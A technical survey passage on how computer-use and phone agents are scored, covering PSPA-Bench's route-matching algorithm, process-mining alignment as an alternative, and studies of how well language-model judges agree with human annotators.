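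AI can do much of this work, though the tests it writes still need checking. Wei and colleagues had a coding agent write their tests and tried them on 450 easy tasks. After each run, a language model also judged the result, and when it disagreed with the test, the system worked out which was wrong. It found 76 runs in which the test was wrong and repaired the test in 68 of them. On a separate set of 120 runs, the tests' agreement with human judgments rose from 85.2% to 94.1%. The method can't find errors that the test and the language model both make, but it still brings a large improvement with little human work.

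*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) measures how well coding agents write tests without seeing a correct solution or any attempt at the task. Scores reflect agreement with the official tests, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. With the same underlying model, seven ordinary coding agents scored between 0.16 and 0.73 on customer-service tasks. The Veritas system, which tells the model exactly what evidence the test will receive and gives it rules for writing fair checks, scored 0.79. On harder terminal tasks it scored only 0.47, still the best result. None of these tasks used a graphical interface, so tests for computer-use agents may be easier or harder to write.

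### Wrong verdicts

A test can fail a run that completed the task. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Of the 57 from OSWorld, 8 had completed the task in a way that the test didn't accept. The review found no such errors among 24 runs from WorkArena, which checks records in the business software ServiceNow. Structured records may be easier to test, but 24 runs is a small sample. If one in ten of WorkArena's recorded failures were wrong, a sample of that size would contain no errors about 8% of the time.

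Dong and colleagues looked only at recorded failures, so their audit can't show how often tests accept bad work. Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Who Grades the Graders?*, a report from the AI data company Scale AI. They used coding models to write 603 sets of tests for office tasks, and every set gave full marks to a correct reference answer. For 38 tasks, they then changed the most important number in the finished document, an error that would make it useless in practice.

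None of the 38 sets of tests failed the altered document. In 25 cases it still received full marks, because no check covered that number. In the other 13, a check caught the error but was only one item among many, so the total score fell by 0.4% to 10.7%.

The 25 perfect scores are a problem for any programmatic test, including pass/fail ones, because a program can't catch an error it has no check for. The other 13 are a problem for partial credit, because a completion ratio that counts every node equally doesn't reflect that one node matters more than all the rest. Shi and colleagues recommend making the essential facts a condition for passing, and using partial scores only alongside that condition. They also suggest testing the tests by damaging a correct answer and seeing whether the score drops. This takes little effort and would have revealed the missing checks in all 25 cases.

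Models wrote all these tests, so the result may not apply to CRAB's, which experts checked. But careful human designers can leave gaps too. *OSWorld 2.0* gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route. If the test checks only the places along the way, an agent can get credit for a driving route.

### Steps and applications that programs can't read

Some steps don't change anything that a program can read. In another CRAB task, the agent must find John Lauphin's email address in the phone's Contacts app and send him a message. A test can confirm that his contact page is on the screen, but not that the agent noted the address. The first solid evidence comes when the agent enters the address in a new email. GPT-4 Turbo found the contact but then used its remaining steps to open the wrong apps, so the machine's state can't show whether it still had the address.

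Other steps leave a visible result that is hard to express as a rule. Wei and colleagues found that a program can list the boxes and arrows in a Draw.io diagram but can't always tell whether an arrow joins the right two boxes. They left out 17 tasks with at least one requirement like this. That keeps the scores reproducible but makes the benchmark less representative of work that depends on how something looks. *OSWorld 2.0* keeps such tasks and has a language model judge the parts that a program can't check, which account for 11.53% of the total score.

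A program also needs access to the application's data. Researchers can easily arrange this on a virtual machine they control, but a bank or an airline won't let them query its database. For *OSWorld 2.0*, the developers built copies of 31 websites, including email, banking and team chat, so they could set the starting data and read the final state. The copies also avoid the faults of live sites. In the audit by Dong and colleagues, 5 of the 23 recorded failures from AssistantBench, whose tasks use the open web, were due to problems such as broken search engines and tests to block bots.

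Building a copy of a service takes a lot of work, and the copy may be simpler than the original. For popular commercial phone apps, it's often easier to score the agent from its trace than to read the app's data. *AndroidLens* does this by showing the agent's screenshots to GPT-4o.

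## Matching actions to steps

A single step in the graph, such as "set filters", may take several taps, so scoring from the trace requires deciding which actions belong to which step before counting the completed steps. Tests of the machine's state avoid this problem. PSPA-Bench uses a language model to assign actions to steps, then uses a simple count to find the route through the graph that best matches the agent's actions.

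### PSPA-Bench's algorithm

Nie and colleagues write the trace as T = (a₁, …, a_L), where L is the number of actions, and use U for the set of unit instructions in the graph.

The language model takes the actions one at a time and assigns each to the unit instruction that the action fulfils, or to nothing (∅) if it fulfils none. This is a function m: T → U ∪ {∅}. For example, a tap on the search bar might be assigned to "enter search page", and a tap on an advertisement to ∅.

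The rest is arithmetic. A program goes through every valid route and counts the nodes that have at least one action assigned to them. The best route, P*, is the one with the highest count:

P* = arg max over P ∈ 𝒫 of Σ_{u ∈ P} 1[there is an aᵢ in T with m(aᵢ) = u]

Here 𝒫 is the set of all valid routes, and 1[…] equals 1 if the bracketed condition is true and 0 otherwise. The agent's score on the task is the fraction of nodes on P* that are matched.

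If several routes have the same count, the program applies three rules in order:

1. Choose the route with more completed flexible nodes, which are the ones that depend on the user's preferences.
2. If that is also a tie, choose the shorter route.
3. If the routes are still tied, choose the one whose matched nodes appear earliest in the trace.

To see how this works, take the dining task and an invented run. The user wants a Sichuan restaurant that costs less than 100 yuan, and the agent does the following before it stops:

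| Action | Unit instruction assigned |
|---|---|
| 1. Taps the app's icon | Open app |
| 2. Taps the search bar | Enter search page |
| 3. Searches for "Sichuan" | Set restaurant type |
| 4. Opens a page of coupons by mistake | None |
| 5. Goes back | None |
| 6. Sets a maximum price | Set filters |
| 7. Taps a restaurant in the results | Select restaurant |

The agent matched three of the six nodes on route A, the direct keyword search: opening the app, entering the search page and selecting a restaurant. On route B, which uses a restaurant type and filters, it matched five of seven. The agent receives the higher of the two scores, 5/7 or 71.4%. It also completed all four flexible nodes on route B, so its separate personalization score is 100%, even though it never reached the recommended dishes.

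The last action shows a limitation of the method. In many apps, tapping a restaurant in a list of results both selects it and opens its page. These are separate nodes in the graph, but m can assign an action to only one of them. A faultless run in such an app might therefore score no more than 6/7, unless the language model assigns a later action, such as scrolling down the page, to the other node.

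### Breaking ties

Ties are common early in a run because routes often share their first steps. If the agent had stopped after its second action, each route would have had two matched nodes, one of them flexible. The tie would go to the shorter route, so the agent would score 2/6 instead of 2/7.

The rule about flexible nodes has no effect on the dining graph, since all the nodes that differ between the two routes are flexible. It can matter in the navigation task, where an agent can either search for the destination directly (a flexible step) or open the route planner (a fixed step) and then set the destination. An agent that opens the route planner, gives up on it and searches directly has matched one node from each alternative, and the rule selects the direct search. The shorter-route rule would give the same result here, but on other graphs preferring flexible nodes could lead to a longer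 route and a lower score.

Nie and colleagues describe the third rule in two ways. In the main text, the program compares when the matched nodes appear in the trace, while in the appendix it compares only the first matched node of each route. The appendix version often can't break the tie, because routes that all begin by opening the app have the same first match.

Routes that are still tied at this point have the same number of matched nodes and the same length, so the overall score is the same whichever one is chosen. The personalization score could still differ, since two routes of equal length may contain different numbers of flexible nodes.

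### Order, repeats and extra actions

The formula checks only whether each node has an action assigned to it. If the agent sets the price filter three times, the node still counts once. *HATS* (2026), a method for generating training runs for agents, uses the same rule. A language model compares an agent's run with a reference run and counts several actions that serve the same reference step as one match. This is sensible because a person might also need several taps to set a filter.

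Extra actions don't lower the score either. The agent in the example would still have scored 5/7 if it had opened the coupon page twenty times. Nie and colleagues measure waste separately, through the time and cost of each task. On their most complex tasks, Mobile-Agent E had the highest completion ratio, with 46.8% of the steps to AppAgent's 37.3%, but it took almost two and a half times as long as AppAgent. Separate measures let readers weigh progress against speed.

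Some extra actions do more harm than wasting time, though. In a shopping task, an agent could add the right item to the cart and then empty the cart. "Add to cart" would still have an action assigned to it, so the agent would keep credit for that step.

Ignoring order can also give full marks to a bad result. Suppose an agent searches for Sichuan restaurants, opens the first one, reads its recommended dishes, and only then sets the price filter. Each node on route B has a matching action, so the score is 7/7. But the agent chose the restaurant before filtering by price, so its dishes may be far too expensive for the user.

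But ignoring order keeps agents from losing credit over arbitrary choices in the graph, such as a fixed sequence for the three filters in the car rental task.

The algorithm returns the matched actions along with the best route, so someone could compute a stricter score by using the actions' positions in the trace to check their order.

### Counting nodes but reporting a fraction

The program chooses the route with the most matched nodes, then reports the fraction of that route's nodes that were matched. The chosen route can therefore have a lower score than another route. Suppose a task has a four-node route and an eight-node route, and the agent matches three nodes on the short route and four on the long one. The program chooses the long route and reports 4/8, or 50%, although the short route would have given 3/4, or 75%.

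This can even lower the score of a finished task. Suppose the two routes share their first and last nodes. The agent completes the first four nodes of the long route, gives up, and then completes the short route from its second node to the end. It has matched all four nodes on the short route and five of the eight on the long one, including the shared last node. Since five is more than four, the algorithm reports 62.5% for a task the agent completed.

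Choosing the highest fraction would instead favor short routes. If the app also had a two-node route, "open app" and "tap saved shortcut", every agent that opened the app would have completed half of it. An agent that went on to complete three of the seven nodes on another route (43%) would get a score of 50% for a shortcut it never tried. The number of matched nodes better indicates which route the agent was attempting. A reasonable compromise would be to check first whether the agent completed any route in full, and to compare counts only if it didn't.

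The dining graph doesn't have this problem because its routes differ by only one node. To see why, let the short route have p nodes, k of them matched, and let the long route have d more nodes and j more matches. The long route wins the count but has the lower fraction if

(k + j) / (p + d) < k / p, which simplifies to jp < kd.

With d = 1, this would require k to be greater than jp, which is impossible because j is at least 1 and k is at most p. The problem therefore arises only when the routes differ in length by at least two nodes.

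### Finding the best route quickly

As written, the algorithm lists every route and counts the matches on each. The dining task has only two routes, so this is easy, but the number of routes doubles with each successive two-way choice. Twenty such choices give 1,048,576 routes, even though the graph has only 61 nodes and 80 arrows if each choice consists of two single-node options that then rejoin.

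The program can give each matched node a value of 1 and each unmatched node a value of 0, then find the path with the highest total without listing the routes. This is a version of the longest-path problem, which is very hard on graphs in general but easy on graphs without cycles. Princeton University's *4.4 Shortest Paths*, part of the website for an algorithms textbook, describes how to solve it by reversing the comparison in a shortest-path method.

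The program visits the nodes in an order that respects the arrows. At each node, it takes the best total among the nodes with arrows into it and adds the node's own value. For the run in the table, the totals are:

| Node | Best total so far |
|---|---|
| Open app | 1 |
| Enter search page | 2 |
| Set search conditions (A) | 2 |
| Set restaurant type (B) | 3 |
| Set filters (B) | 4 |
| Select restaurant | 5 |
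| Open restaurant's page | 5 |
| Check recommended dishes | 5 |

At "select restaurant", the program has a total of 2 from route A or 4 from route B, so it keeps the 4 and adds 1. Tracing the choices backwards from the end gives route B. Princeton University's code uses the same method for a scheduling problem, and its running time is proportional to the number of nodes plus arrows. For the graph with twenty choices, that means processing 141 nodes and arrows instead of more than a million routes.

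The program can apply the first two tie-breaks during this calculation by storing the number of flexible matches and the route length alongside each total, then comparing them when totals are equal. It can also find the route with the highest fraction by storing the best total for each possible length, which takes longer but is still far quicker than listing every route. PSPA-Bench therefore didn't have to maximise the count to keep the computation practical.

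### The published judge prompt

The prompt that Nie and colleagues published for the language model doesn't match their algorithm. In it, they give the model screenshots from the run and a checklist made from the graph, and ask it to mark each sub-task 1 if the agent completed it and 0 if not. They don't ask which action fulfilled which step, so the answer doesn't contain the function m. A program could put these marks into the formula in place of the matches, but they don't say whether theirs does.

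Marking steps has an advantage over assigning actions when one action completes two steps. If a tap both selects a restaurant and opens its page, it can count for both steps, so the agent can still get full marks.

The prompt also excludes any step whose prerequisites the agent hasn't completed. The formula has no such rule. Suppose an agent opens the app, sees a suitable restaurant among the recommendations on the home screen, opens its page and reads the recommended dishes, without ever entering the search page. Under the formula, it has matched three of the six nodes on route A and scores 50%. Under the prompt, the missing search page rules out every step after it, so only "open app" counts and the agent scores 1/6, or 16.7%, even though it may have found exactly what the user wanted.

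The rule also makes the judge's errors affect the score more. If an agent completes all of route A but the judge misses that it entered the search page, the formula would give 5/6, while the prompt's rule reduces the score to 1/6. CRAB has a similar rule, but it uses programs to check the machine's state. A language model that works from screenshots is more likely to miss a prerequisite, so the rule is riskier here.

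On the other hand, the rule can penalize the agent that set its price filter too late. The checklist requires the agent to set the search conditions before selecting a restaurant. A judge that enforces this order would reject the selection and the steps that depend on it, which are the restaurant's page and the dishes. The agent would then get credit for four of seven nodes, or 57.1%. But the rule in the prompt mentions only whether the dependency is complete, not when, so a judge could accept all seven steps because the filter was set by the end of the run.

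The checklist also treats alternatives differently, grouping routes A and B under a single step called "set conditions" because either route is enough. If the score is based on the checklist's main steps, both routes have six. An agent that enters the search page and sets a restaurant type, but no filters, would score 2/6 because it hasn't finished either route. The formula would give it 3/7.

These differences make the published scores harder to interpret. To reproduce the scores, a reader would need to know which rules the program applied after the model returned its marks.

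### Alignment in process mining

Researchers in process mining, the study of business processes through the records they leave in software, worked on a similar matching problem more than a decade earlier. They compared a process model, which is a diagram of how a company should handle a request, with an event log, which records what its staff did in each case. This comparison is called conformance checking.

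In *Towards Robust Conformance Checking* (2011), Adriansyah, van Dongen and van der Aalst wanted to fix an existing method that could give a fitness below 100% to a log simulated from the model itself. In their models, each task has a list of the sets of earlier tasks that can enable it, so a task can require both of two earlier tasks or either of them, much like the AND and OR joins in MobiAgent.

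Their method looks for unsatisfied events, which are actions whose required predecessors are missing from the earlier part of the trace. One of their measures of fitness is

1 − (unsatisfied events / all events in the trace).

For the agent that set its price filter last, the only unsatisfied event is selecting the restaurant. Opening the page and reading the dishes follow correctly from that selection, so the score is 6/7, or 85.7%. A strict reading of PSPA-Bench's prompt would give a lower score because it would reject the later steps as well.

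However, the measure isn't suitable for scoring progress on its own, because it detects steps that happened too early but doesn't penalize steps that never happened. If an agent opens the app and then stops, its only event is satisfied, so its fitness is 100%.

The same researchers' *Conformance checking using cost-based fitness analysis* (2011) reports both skipped and inserted activities. van der Aalst, Adriansyah and van Dongen (2012), in *Replaying History on Process Models for Conformance Checking and Performance Analysis*, set out the approach in full. They place a trace next to one complete route through the process model and line the two up using three kinds of move:

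- **Synchronous move:** the trace and the route both contain the step at this point.
- **Log-only move:** the trace contains a step that the route doesn't have here.
- **Model-only move:** the route requires a step that the trace doesn't have here.

In their standard version, a synchronous move costs 0 and each of the others costs 1. Pairing two different steps is given a cost so high that it never happens. The best alignment has the lowest total cost over all complete routes.

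To turn the cost into a score between 0 and 1, van der Aalst and colleagues divide it by the cost of the worst case, in which nothing matches. For a single trace, that is the number of actions in the trace plus the number of steps on the shortest route:

fitness = 1 − (cost of the best alignment / worst-case cost)

*A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) uses the same calculation and describes alignment as the current state of the art.

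### One trace aligned both ways

The agent that set its price filter last makes a good test. Assume that in this app, one tap selects a restaurant and another opens its page, so that the trace has seven actions and each fulfils one step. PSPA-Bench's formula finds a match for every node on route B and gives 7/7. The best alignment from process mining also uses route B:

| Agent's trace | Route B | Move | Cost |
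|---|---|---|---|
| Open app | Open app | Synchronous | 0 |
| Enter search page | Enter search page | Synchronous | 0 |
| Set restaurant type | Set restaurant type | Synchronous | 0 |
| – | Set filters | Model-only | 1 |
| Select restaurant | Select restaurant | Synchronous | 0 |
| Open restaurant's page | Open restaurant's page | Synchronous | 0 |
| Check recommended dishes | Check recommended dishes | Synchronous | 0 |
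| Set filters | – | Log-only | 1 |

The late filter counts as two mismatches, one for the missing filter step in the route and one for the extra filter action later in the trace. The worst case is 7 + 6 = 13 mismatches, because the trace has seven actions and the shortest route, route A, has six steps. The fitness is therefore 1 − 2/13, or 84.6%.

The same seven actions have now received four different scores:

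| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| PSPA-Bench's formula | 100% |
| Unsatisfied events | 85.7% |
| Process-mining alignment | 84.6% |
| PSPA-Bench's prompt, if the judge enforces order | 57.1% |

The fairest score depends on the restaurant's price, which none of these methods checks. If the restaurant happens to cost less than 100 yuan, the user has what they asked for and 100% is reasonable. But if it costs 300 yuan, even 57.1% seems too high, because the agent has failed at the main part of the task.

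Alignment is most useful here for showing what went wrong. The formula gives a perfect score, but the two lines with a cost of 1 show that the agent set the filter in the wrong place.

### What alignment measures

There is a simple relationship between alignment and the completion ratio. Let s be the number of synchronous moves, L the number of actions in the trace, and n the number of steps on the chosen route. The trace then has L − s actions left over, and the route has n − s steps left over, so the cost is L + n − 2s. If the chosen route is also the shortest one, the fitness becomes

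1 − (L + n − 2s) / (L + n) = 2s / (L + n).

This alignment score is the harmonic mean of s/n, the share of the route that the agent completed in the right order, and s/L, the share of its actions that contributed. It therefore combines progress with efficiency, whereas PSPA-Bench reports the two separately.

This makes the score harder to read as a measure of progress. An agent that opens the dining app and stops has a fitness of 2/7, or 28.6%, although it has completed only one of the six steps on route A. If it instead makes 13 pointless taps after opening the app, its fitness falls to 10%. The formula gives it 1/6 in both cases, which is easier to explain to someone who wants to know how much of the task got done.

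On a single route, the optimal alignment matches as many actions to steps as possible in the right order. These matches form the longest common subsequence, which Xing and colleagues used to compare an agent's run with a reference path. Process mining extends this comparison to every route in a graph.

Alignment also chooses between routes better than PSPA-Bench's formula does, because route steps missing from the trace add to the cost. The agent that abandoned the eight-node route and then finished the four-node one took seven actions. Its trace has five synchronous moves and a cost of 5 when aligned with the long route, and four synchronous moves and a cost of 3 when aligned with the short one. Alignment therefore selects the short route, which the agent finished, though the three wasted actions lower the trace's fitness to 8/11, or 72.7%.

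Designers can change the costs to avoid penalizing exploration. van der Aalst and colleagues point out that skipping a payment may deserve a much higher cost than skipping a minor check, and that replacing one kind of examination with a similar one may deserve a lower cost than omitting it. For a computer-use agent, scrolling could have zero cost and an unwanted purchase a very high one. If every log-only move has zero cost, the agent that finished the short route scores 100%. These costs are a matter of judgment, and two careful designers could easily choose different ones.

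Steps that can be done in any order are a bigger difficulty. If the car rental graph fixes the order of its three filters and the agent applies them in reverse, only one filter can match, just as with a reference path. A correct five-step run then has three synchronous moves and a fitness of 60%. Process models can avoid this by allowing the filters in any order. PSPA-Bench's graphs can't represent that compactly, so adding strict alignment without redrawing them could make the scores worse.

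A graph can also be too permissive. Van der Aalst and colleagues tested four models against a log of 1,391 reimbursement requests. One model allowed almost any sequence, including registering a request, deciding on it five times and rejecting it. Its fitness was a perfect 1 because nothing in the log could violate it. They therefore also measured precision, which falls when a model allows much more than people do in practice. This model's precision was only 0.41. Task graphs need a similar check, because an agent's high score might mean only that the graph accepts almost anything.

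Another of their models allowed just one sequence of five steps. Only 455 of the requests, about 33%, followed it exactly, but its fitness over the whole log was 0.8 because most of the other requests shared several steps with that sequence. Partial scores for agents can likewise have a high average even when few runs match completely.

### Computing alignments for agents

Finding the best alignment can take a lot of computation. Adriansyah and colleagues note that the number of ways to match a case to their type of model can grow exponentially with the number of events. They use A*, a search method that tries the most promising options first and still guarantees the best answer.

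The problem is much easier for graphs like PSPA-Bench's, where each path is one complete run. Geneticists solve a similar problem when they align DNA sequences to graphs of genetic variation between people. Rautiainen, Mäkinen and Marschall (2019), in *Bit-parallel sequence-to-graph alignment*, describe existing methods that take time proportional to |V| + m|E|, where |V| is the number of nodes, |E| the number of arrows and m the length of the sequence. The same approach works for agents if the alignment has to cover a complete path and can't pair different steps. The dining graph has eight nodes and eight arrows, so a trace of seven actions would take roughly 8 + 7 × 8 = 64 small calculations.

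The difficulty returns when the agent can do steps in any order, because this type of graph then grows so quickly. With thirty filters, even the merged version would need about 16 billion filter nodes. A search like A* can help because it doesn't have to build the whole graph first.

The main obstacle to using alignment for computer-use agents is probably matching actions to steps, rather than the speed of the calculation. Van der Aalst and colleagues assume that each event already has a label connecting it to a step in the model. A business system may record "check ticket" or "pay compensation", but a phone records a tap at a certain position. A language model would have to assign the taps to steps, as in PSPA-Bench, before a program could align them.

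Matching actions to steps is easier for agents that call software tools by name. *AgentLTL* (2026) adapts conformance checking to these agents and represents each tool call as a typed event. A program tests the trace against rules written in a formal logic, with no language model as judge. Unlike a test of the answer alone, this method can distinguish two runs that reach the same correct answer by different procedures.

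*Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining* (2025) applies alignment to the written reasoning of language models. It turns each piece of reasoning into a small process model and aligns that model with a reference trace, using the same synchronous and one-sided moves.

With its merged recordings, ElderBench comes closer to strict alignment on a graphical interface. Zhan and colleagues accept an action only if it matches an arrow leading out of the agent's current node, and a run succeeds only if the agent declares the task finished at a node marked as an end state. This enforces order without a language model, but the agent that chose its restaurant before setting a filter would have that tap rejected unless one of the recordings showed the same order.

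## How ambiguous matching is, and how far judges can be trusted

Suppose someone wants a nearby hotpot restaurant that costs less than 100 yuan. The agent opens the dining app, enters the search page, types "hotpot under 100 yuan nearby", selects a restaurant, opens its page and reads the recommended dishes. In PSPA-Bench's checklist, the typed text could match either the keyword search step on route A, because the agent typed keywords, or the restaurant type step on route B, because "hotpot" is a type of restaurant.

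The score depends on which step the judge picks:

| What the typed text counts as | Steps with unmet prerequisites | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Search conditions (route A) | None | 6/6 |
| Restaurant type (route B) | Counted | 6/7 |
| Restaurant type (route B) | Refused | 3/7 |

Route A has no separate filter step, so the run is complete. On route B, the run is missing the filter step. The agent then gets credit for the other six steps, or for only the first three if the judge gives no credit for steps that depend on the filters.

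The judge could avoid the choice by counting the search for both steps. Each route would then have six matched steps, three of them flexible, and PSPA-Bench's tie-break would pick the shorter one, route A, for a score of 6/6. That score is fair if the app's search used the whole phrase. But some apps might match only the word "hotpot", in which case the search did not limit the price and 6/7 is more accurate. The agent typed the same words either way, so the judge also has to look at the search results.

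### Where the ambiguity comes from

In the hotpot search, one action may serve two sub-goals. How often this happens depends on the size of the sub-goals. In OSWorld-Pro, Wang and colleagues found that only 1.7% of the agents' steps targeted two or more sub-goals, but each completed sub-goal took 6.2 steps on average. A node in PSPA-Bench may be a single tap, so overlaps are probably more common there.

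Agents sometimes complete only part of a step. If the user specified a price and a distance and the agent sets only the price, neither a yes nor a no is quite right for "set filters". Wang and colleagues try to prevent this by telling the model that writes their sub-goals to give each one a single objective and to split any that has two. However, splitting also changes how much each part of the task counts.

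The graph may omit valid routes. An agent might open a suitable restaurant from the user's list of favorites, a step that neither route in the dining graph includes. One solution is to specify what the agent must find out, but not how. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) does this for 220 web tasks. For a question about a protection plan, the agent must have seen the plan's name, price, accident coverage and warranty terms, on any page. Two annotators independently wrote these requirements for 50 of the tasks, and a third found their lists equivalent for 48. People can evidently agree on what an agent must find out, even when there are many ways to do so.

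A judge that works from screenshots can also miss what happened between them. *WindowsWorld* (2026), a benchmark of office work across several desktop applications, found that the judge wrongly gave credit when an action seemed to have worked but another window was covering the real result. The judge also wrongly withheld credit when the agent briefly reached the right state and then minimized the window.

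Finally, a step may be impossible. A sub-goal might require the agent to choose a file menu option that doesn't exist in this version of the program. A judge can't easily tell whether the option is missing or the agent just hasn't found it yet, at least until the agent has opened every submenu. If two of a task's eight sub-goals are impossible and still count, a faultless agent scores only 75%.

Judges who see the same screens may still disagree about how much evidence is enough. In one of Nam and colleagues' tasks, a human annotator and a GPT model accepted an answer the agent took from a page of search results. Two other models, Qwen and Gemini, required the agent to open the city's own alerts page. A written rule about how much evidence the task requires would settle that disagreement, but more screenshots wouldn't.

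### PSPA-Bench's check against people

Nie and colleagues tested their judge on 100 traces from the shopping, dining, navigation and travel scenarios. After practicing on 20 other traces, three trained annotators independently marked which unit instructions the agent had completed in each of the 100. A majority vote settled disagreements.

The annotators' agreement had a kappa of 0.87. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

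κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of matching marks, and pₑ is the share that would match by chance, given how often each rater says yes. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The correction matters when one answer is much more common than the other. In the LlamaTouch comparison, for example, a rule that marked every run as failed would agree with the human reviewers about 94% of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

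PSPA-Bench's judge agreed with the majority vote on 93% of the marks, with a kappa of 0.86. From these figures, chance agreement works out to 50%, so a lopsided mix of answers didn't inflate the 93%. The judge did slightly better on fixed steps (94%) than on flexible ones (91%), where it often has to decide whether a choice fits the user's preferences.

It also marked about 3% more steps as complete than people did, since people agreed with 92% of the steps it marked and it found 95% of the steps they marked. This would raise a completion ratio of 50% to about 52%, which is a small bias for an average over many tasks.

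A score for a single task is less reliable. If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, the judge would mark all six steps of route A correctly only about 65% of the time. Each wrong mark changes the score by 17 percentage points.

Nie and colleagues sorted the disagreements by cause:

| Cause | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|
| The agent only partly completed the step | 42% |
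| The agent took a valid route that the checklist lacked | 31% |
| The screen changed between screenshots | 27% |

The second cause, missing routes, is a fault in the checklist, so a better judge wouldn't necessarily fix it. Adding the routes could raise the agreement from 93% to about 95%, if it resolved all of those cases. Splitting compound steps might resolve many of the cases in the first group. So a good part of the remaining error comes from how people wrote the task, and they can reduce it without better models.

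The study's annotators marked which steps the agent had completed, but not which action completed each one, so the study can't be used to check whether the judge matched the right actions. A judge could credit "select restaurant" to a tap on an advertisement and still be right that the step was completed, because the agent selected a restaurant later. This error wouldn't affect the completion ratio, but it would mislead anyone who used the matches to check the order of the steps or find where the agent went wrong.

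### Consistent but wrong

Nie and colleagues also ran the judge five times on the same 100 traces at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output. The results were 98.7% consistent. This helps anyone reproducing a score, but it doesn't show that the score is right. The judge disagreed with people on 7% of the marks, and far fewer than that changed between runs, so most of its errors must have been the same each time. A majority vote over the five runs would remove very few of them. For example, a judge that always reads the hotpot search as route B would give a finished task 6/7 on every run.

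Agreement between two different models is somewhat better evidence, but it has a similar weakness, because models can share the same biases. In *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests phone agents on personalized tasks, the judge agreed with human annotators on 95.7% of the individual criteria and with a second model on 95.9%. The two figures happen to be close here, but only agreement with humans tests accuracy. There is also no rate of agreement between humans to compare it with, because the two annotators each labeled a different half of the traces.

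Using a bigger model doesn't reliably help either. *iOSWorld* (2026), another phone benchmark, collected human grades for 128 traces and had five alternative judges score them. Larger judges, and judges from the same model family as the agent, agreed with the human grades no better than the original judge did. The full-size GPT-5.4 did worse because it systematically rejected too much, so running it again would presumably have given the same low scores.

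### How people labeled OSWorld-Pro

OSWorld-Pro (Wang and colleagues, September 2026) includes the most detailed human check so far. People labeled every step of an agent's run on each of 305 desktop tasks, which have 2,814 sub-goals in total. The 67,264 labels took more than 5,000 hours to produce.

A language model split each task into sub-goals, then people corrected the lists. They kept a task only if its goal was completely clear and each sub-goal depended on the ones before it. This excluded tasks with unrelated sub-goals, such as opening a video and then an unconnected document.

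The annotators answered four questions about each step, in order:

1. Which sub-goal is the agent working on?
2. Can the agent complete that sub-goal in this environment?
3. Did the step make visible progress toward it?
4. Did the step complete it?

One example is a task to add a slide to the end of a presentation, give it a title and save the file under a new name. A click on "New Slide" targets the sub-goal of creating the slide. If the slide appears in the right place, the click both advances that sub-goal and completes it. Closing a leftover menu afterwards still belongs to the same sub-goal but doesn't complete it again.

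The guidelines settle many cases that would otherwise be a matter of taste. Rechecking finished work doesn't count as progress unless it reveals a problem that changes what the agent does next. If a required file is missing, making a substitute doesn't make the sub-goal possible, but retrieving the same file from elsewhere does.

A reviewer labeled each trace without seeing the annotator's labels, then compared the two sets. If they disagreed on more than 5% of the steps, the task went back for rework. Before any discussion, their agreement (kappa) was 0.987 on the target, 0.940 on completion, 0.869 on progress and 0.847 on feasibility. These figures are very high, so trained people can agree on the answers to these questions.

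### What the best judge gets right

Wang and colleagues then gave the same four questions to language models. Their first design sent a separate request for each sub-goal at each step, which could mean thousands of requests per trace. The final version sends the whole trace in one request, which can include hundreds of screenshots. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could handle requests of that size.

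The results are macro-F1 scores. F1 combines the share of a judge's "yes" answers that are right with the share of true "yes" cases it finds. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", so a rare answer counts as much as a common one.

| Question about the step | People | Best judge |
|---|---|---|
| Which sub-goal it targets | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Whether the sub-goal is feasible | 91.6 | 61.9 |
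| Whether the step makes progress | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Whether it completes the sub-goal | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The judge is almost as good as people at identifying the target, but this is an easier problem than matching a trace to PSPA-Bench's graphs. The sub-goals form a single sequence with no alternative routes, so the judge never faces a choice like the one between routes A and B. A step can target only the previous step's sub-goal or the one after it, so the judge mostly has to notice when the agent moves on. It also reads the agent's written reasoning, which often states what the agent is trying to do.

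The completion figure of 94.3 leaves out steps where the judge had already gone wrong on feasibility or progress, because Wang and colleagues scored each answer only if the previous one was right. A fairer measure is how often the judge correctly decided, over the whole trace, whether the agent had completed a sub-goal. It was right for 94.1% of sub-goals, close to the 95.6% for people. Its completion ratio for a task was off by 7 percentage points on average, compared with 4 for the human reviewers.

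The judge does much worse on feasibility. People considered the sub-goal impossible in 15.3% of cases and the judge in only 5.1%, so the judge found at most a third of the impossible cases. Its score of 61.9 looks weak, since always answering "feasible" would score about 46. The same model scored higher, at 67.5, with its reasoning switched off. Perhaps with more reasoning, the model finds more ways the agent might still succeed.

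This weakness doesn't directly affect OSWorld-Pro's published success rates, because those rates count only the sub-goals that people considered feasible. A benchmark without those human labels would have to trust the judge or penalize agents for failing impossible sub-goals.

Progress is difficult to judge for a different reason, which is that reasonable judges can disagree about it. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that adds a new function to a program and introduces a bug at the same time. A judge could reasonably answer either way, depending on whether it focuses on the function or the bug. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) similarly reports that its verifier agreed with people less about the agent's process than about the outcome in all three settings tested. The paper attributes this to process being more subjective.

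Sub-goals are not necessarily harder to judge than final results. In *WindowsWorld*, two annotators checked 518 intermediate checkpoints, and the judge's kappa was 0.87 on these and 0.83 on the final results. It is better to ask a judge whether the agent reached a certain state than whether a step was useful, because the first question is much easier to answer and is all that a completion ratio requires.

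Good judging can be cheap. Running the best judge on all the traces cost about $250. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in the family, cost about $15 at its highest reasoning setting and judged 91.2% of the sub-goals correctly.

### Judging longer traces

Long traces are where partial scores are most useful, but they give the judge more to read. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GUIDE*, measured the effect on 932 traces from an e-commerce platform, with tasks such as managing orders and listing products. People had labeled each run as a success or failure. The table shows how often three judges agreed with them:

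| Judge | Under 10 steps | 20–30 steps | 30–40 steps | 50–80 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebJudge | 92.9% | 89.0% | 89.5% | 75.0% |
| Plan first | 94.1% | 88.3% | 67.1% | 27.3% |
| GUIDE | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96.1% | 93.2% |

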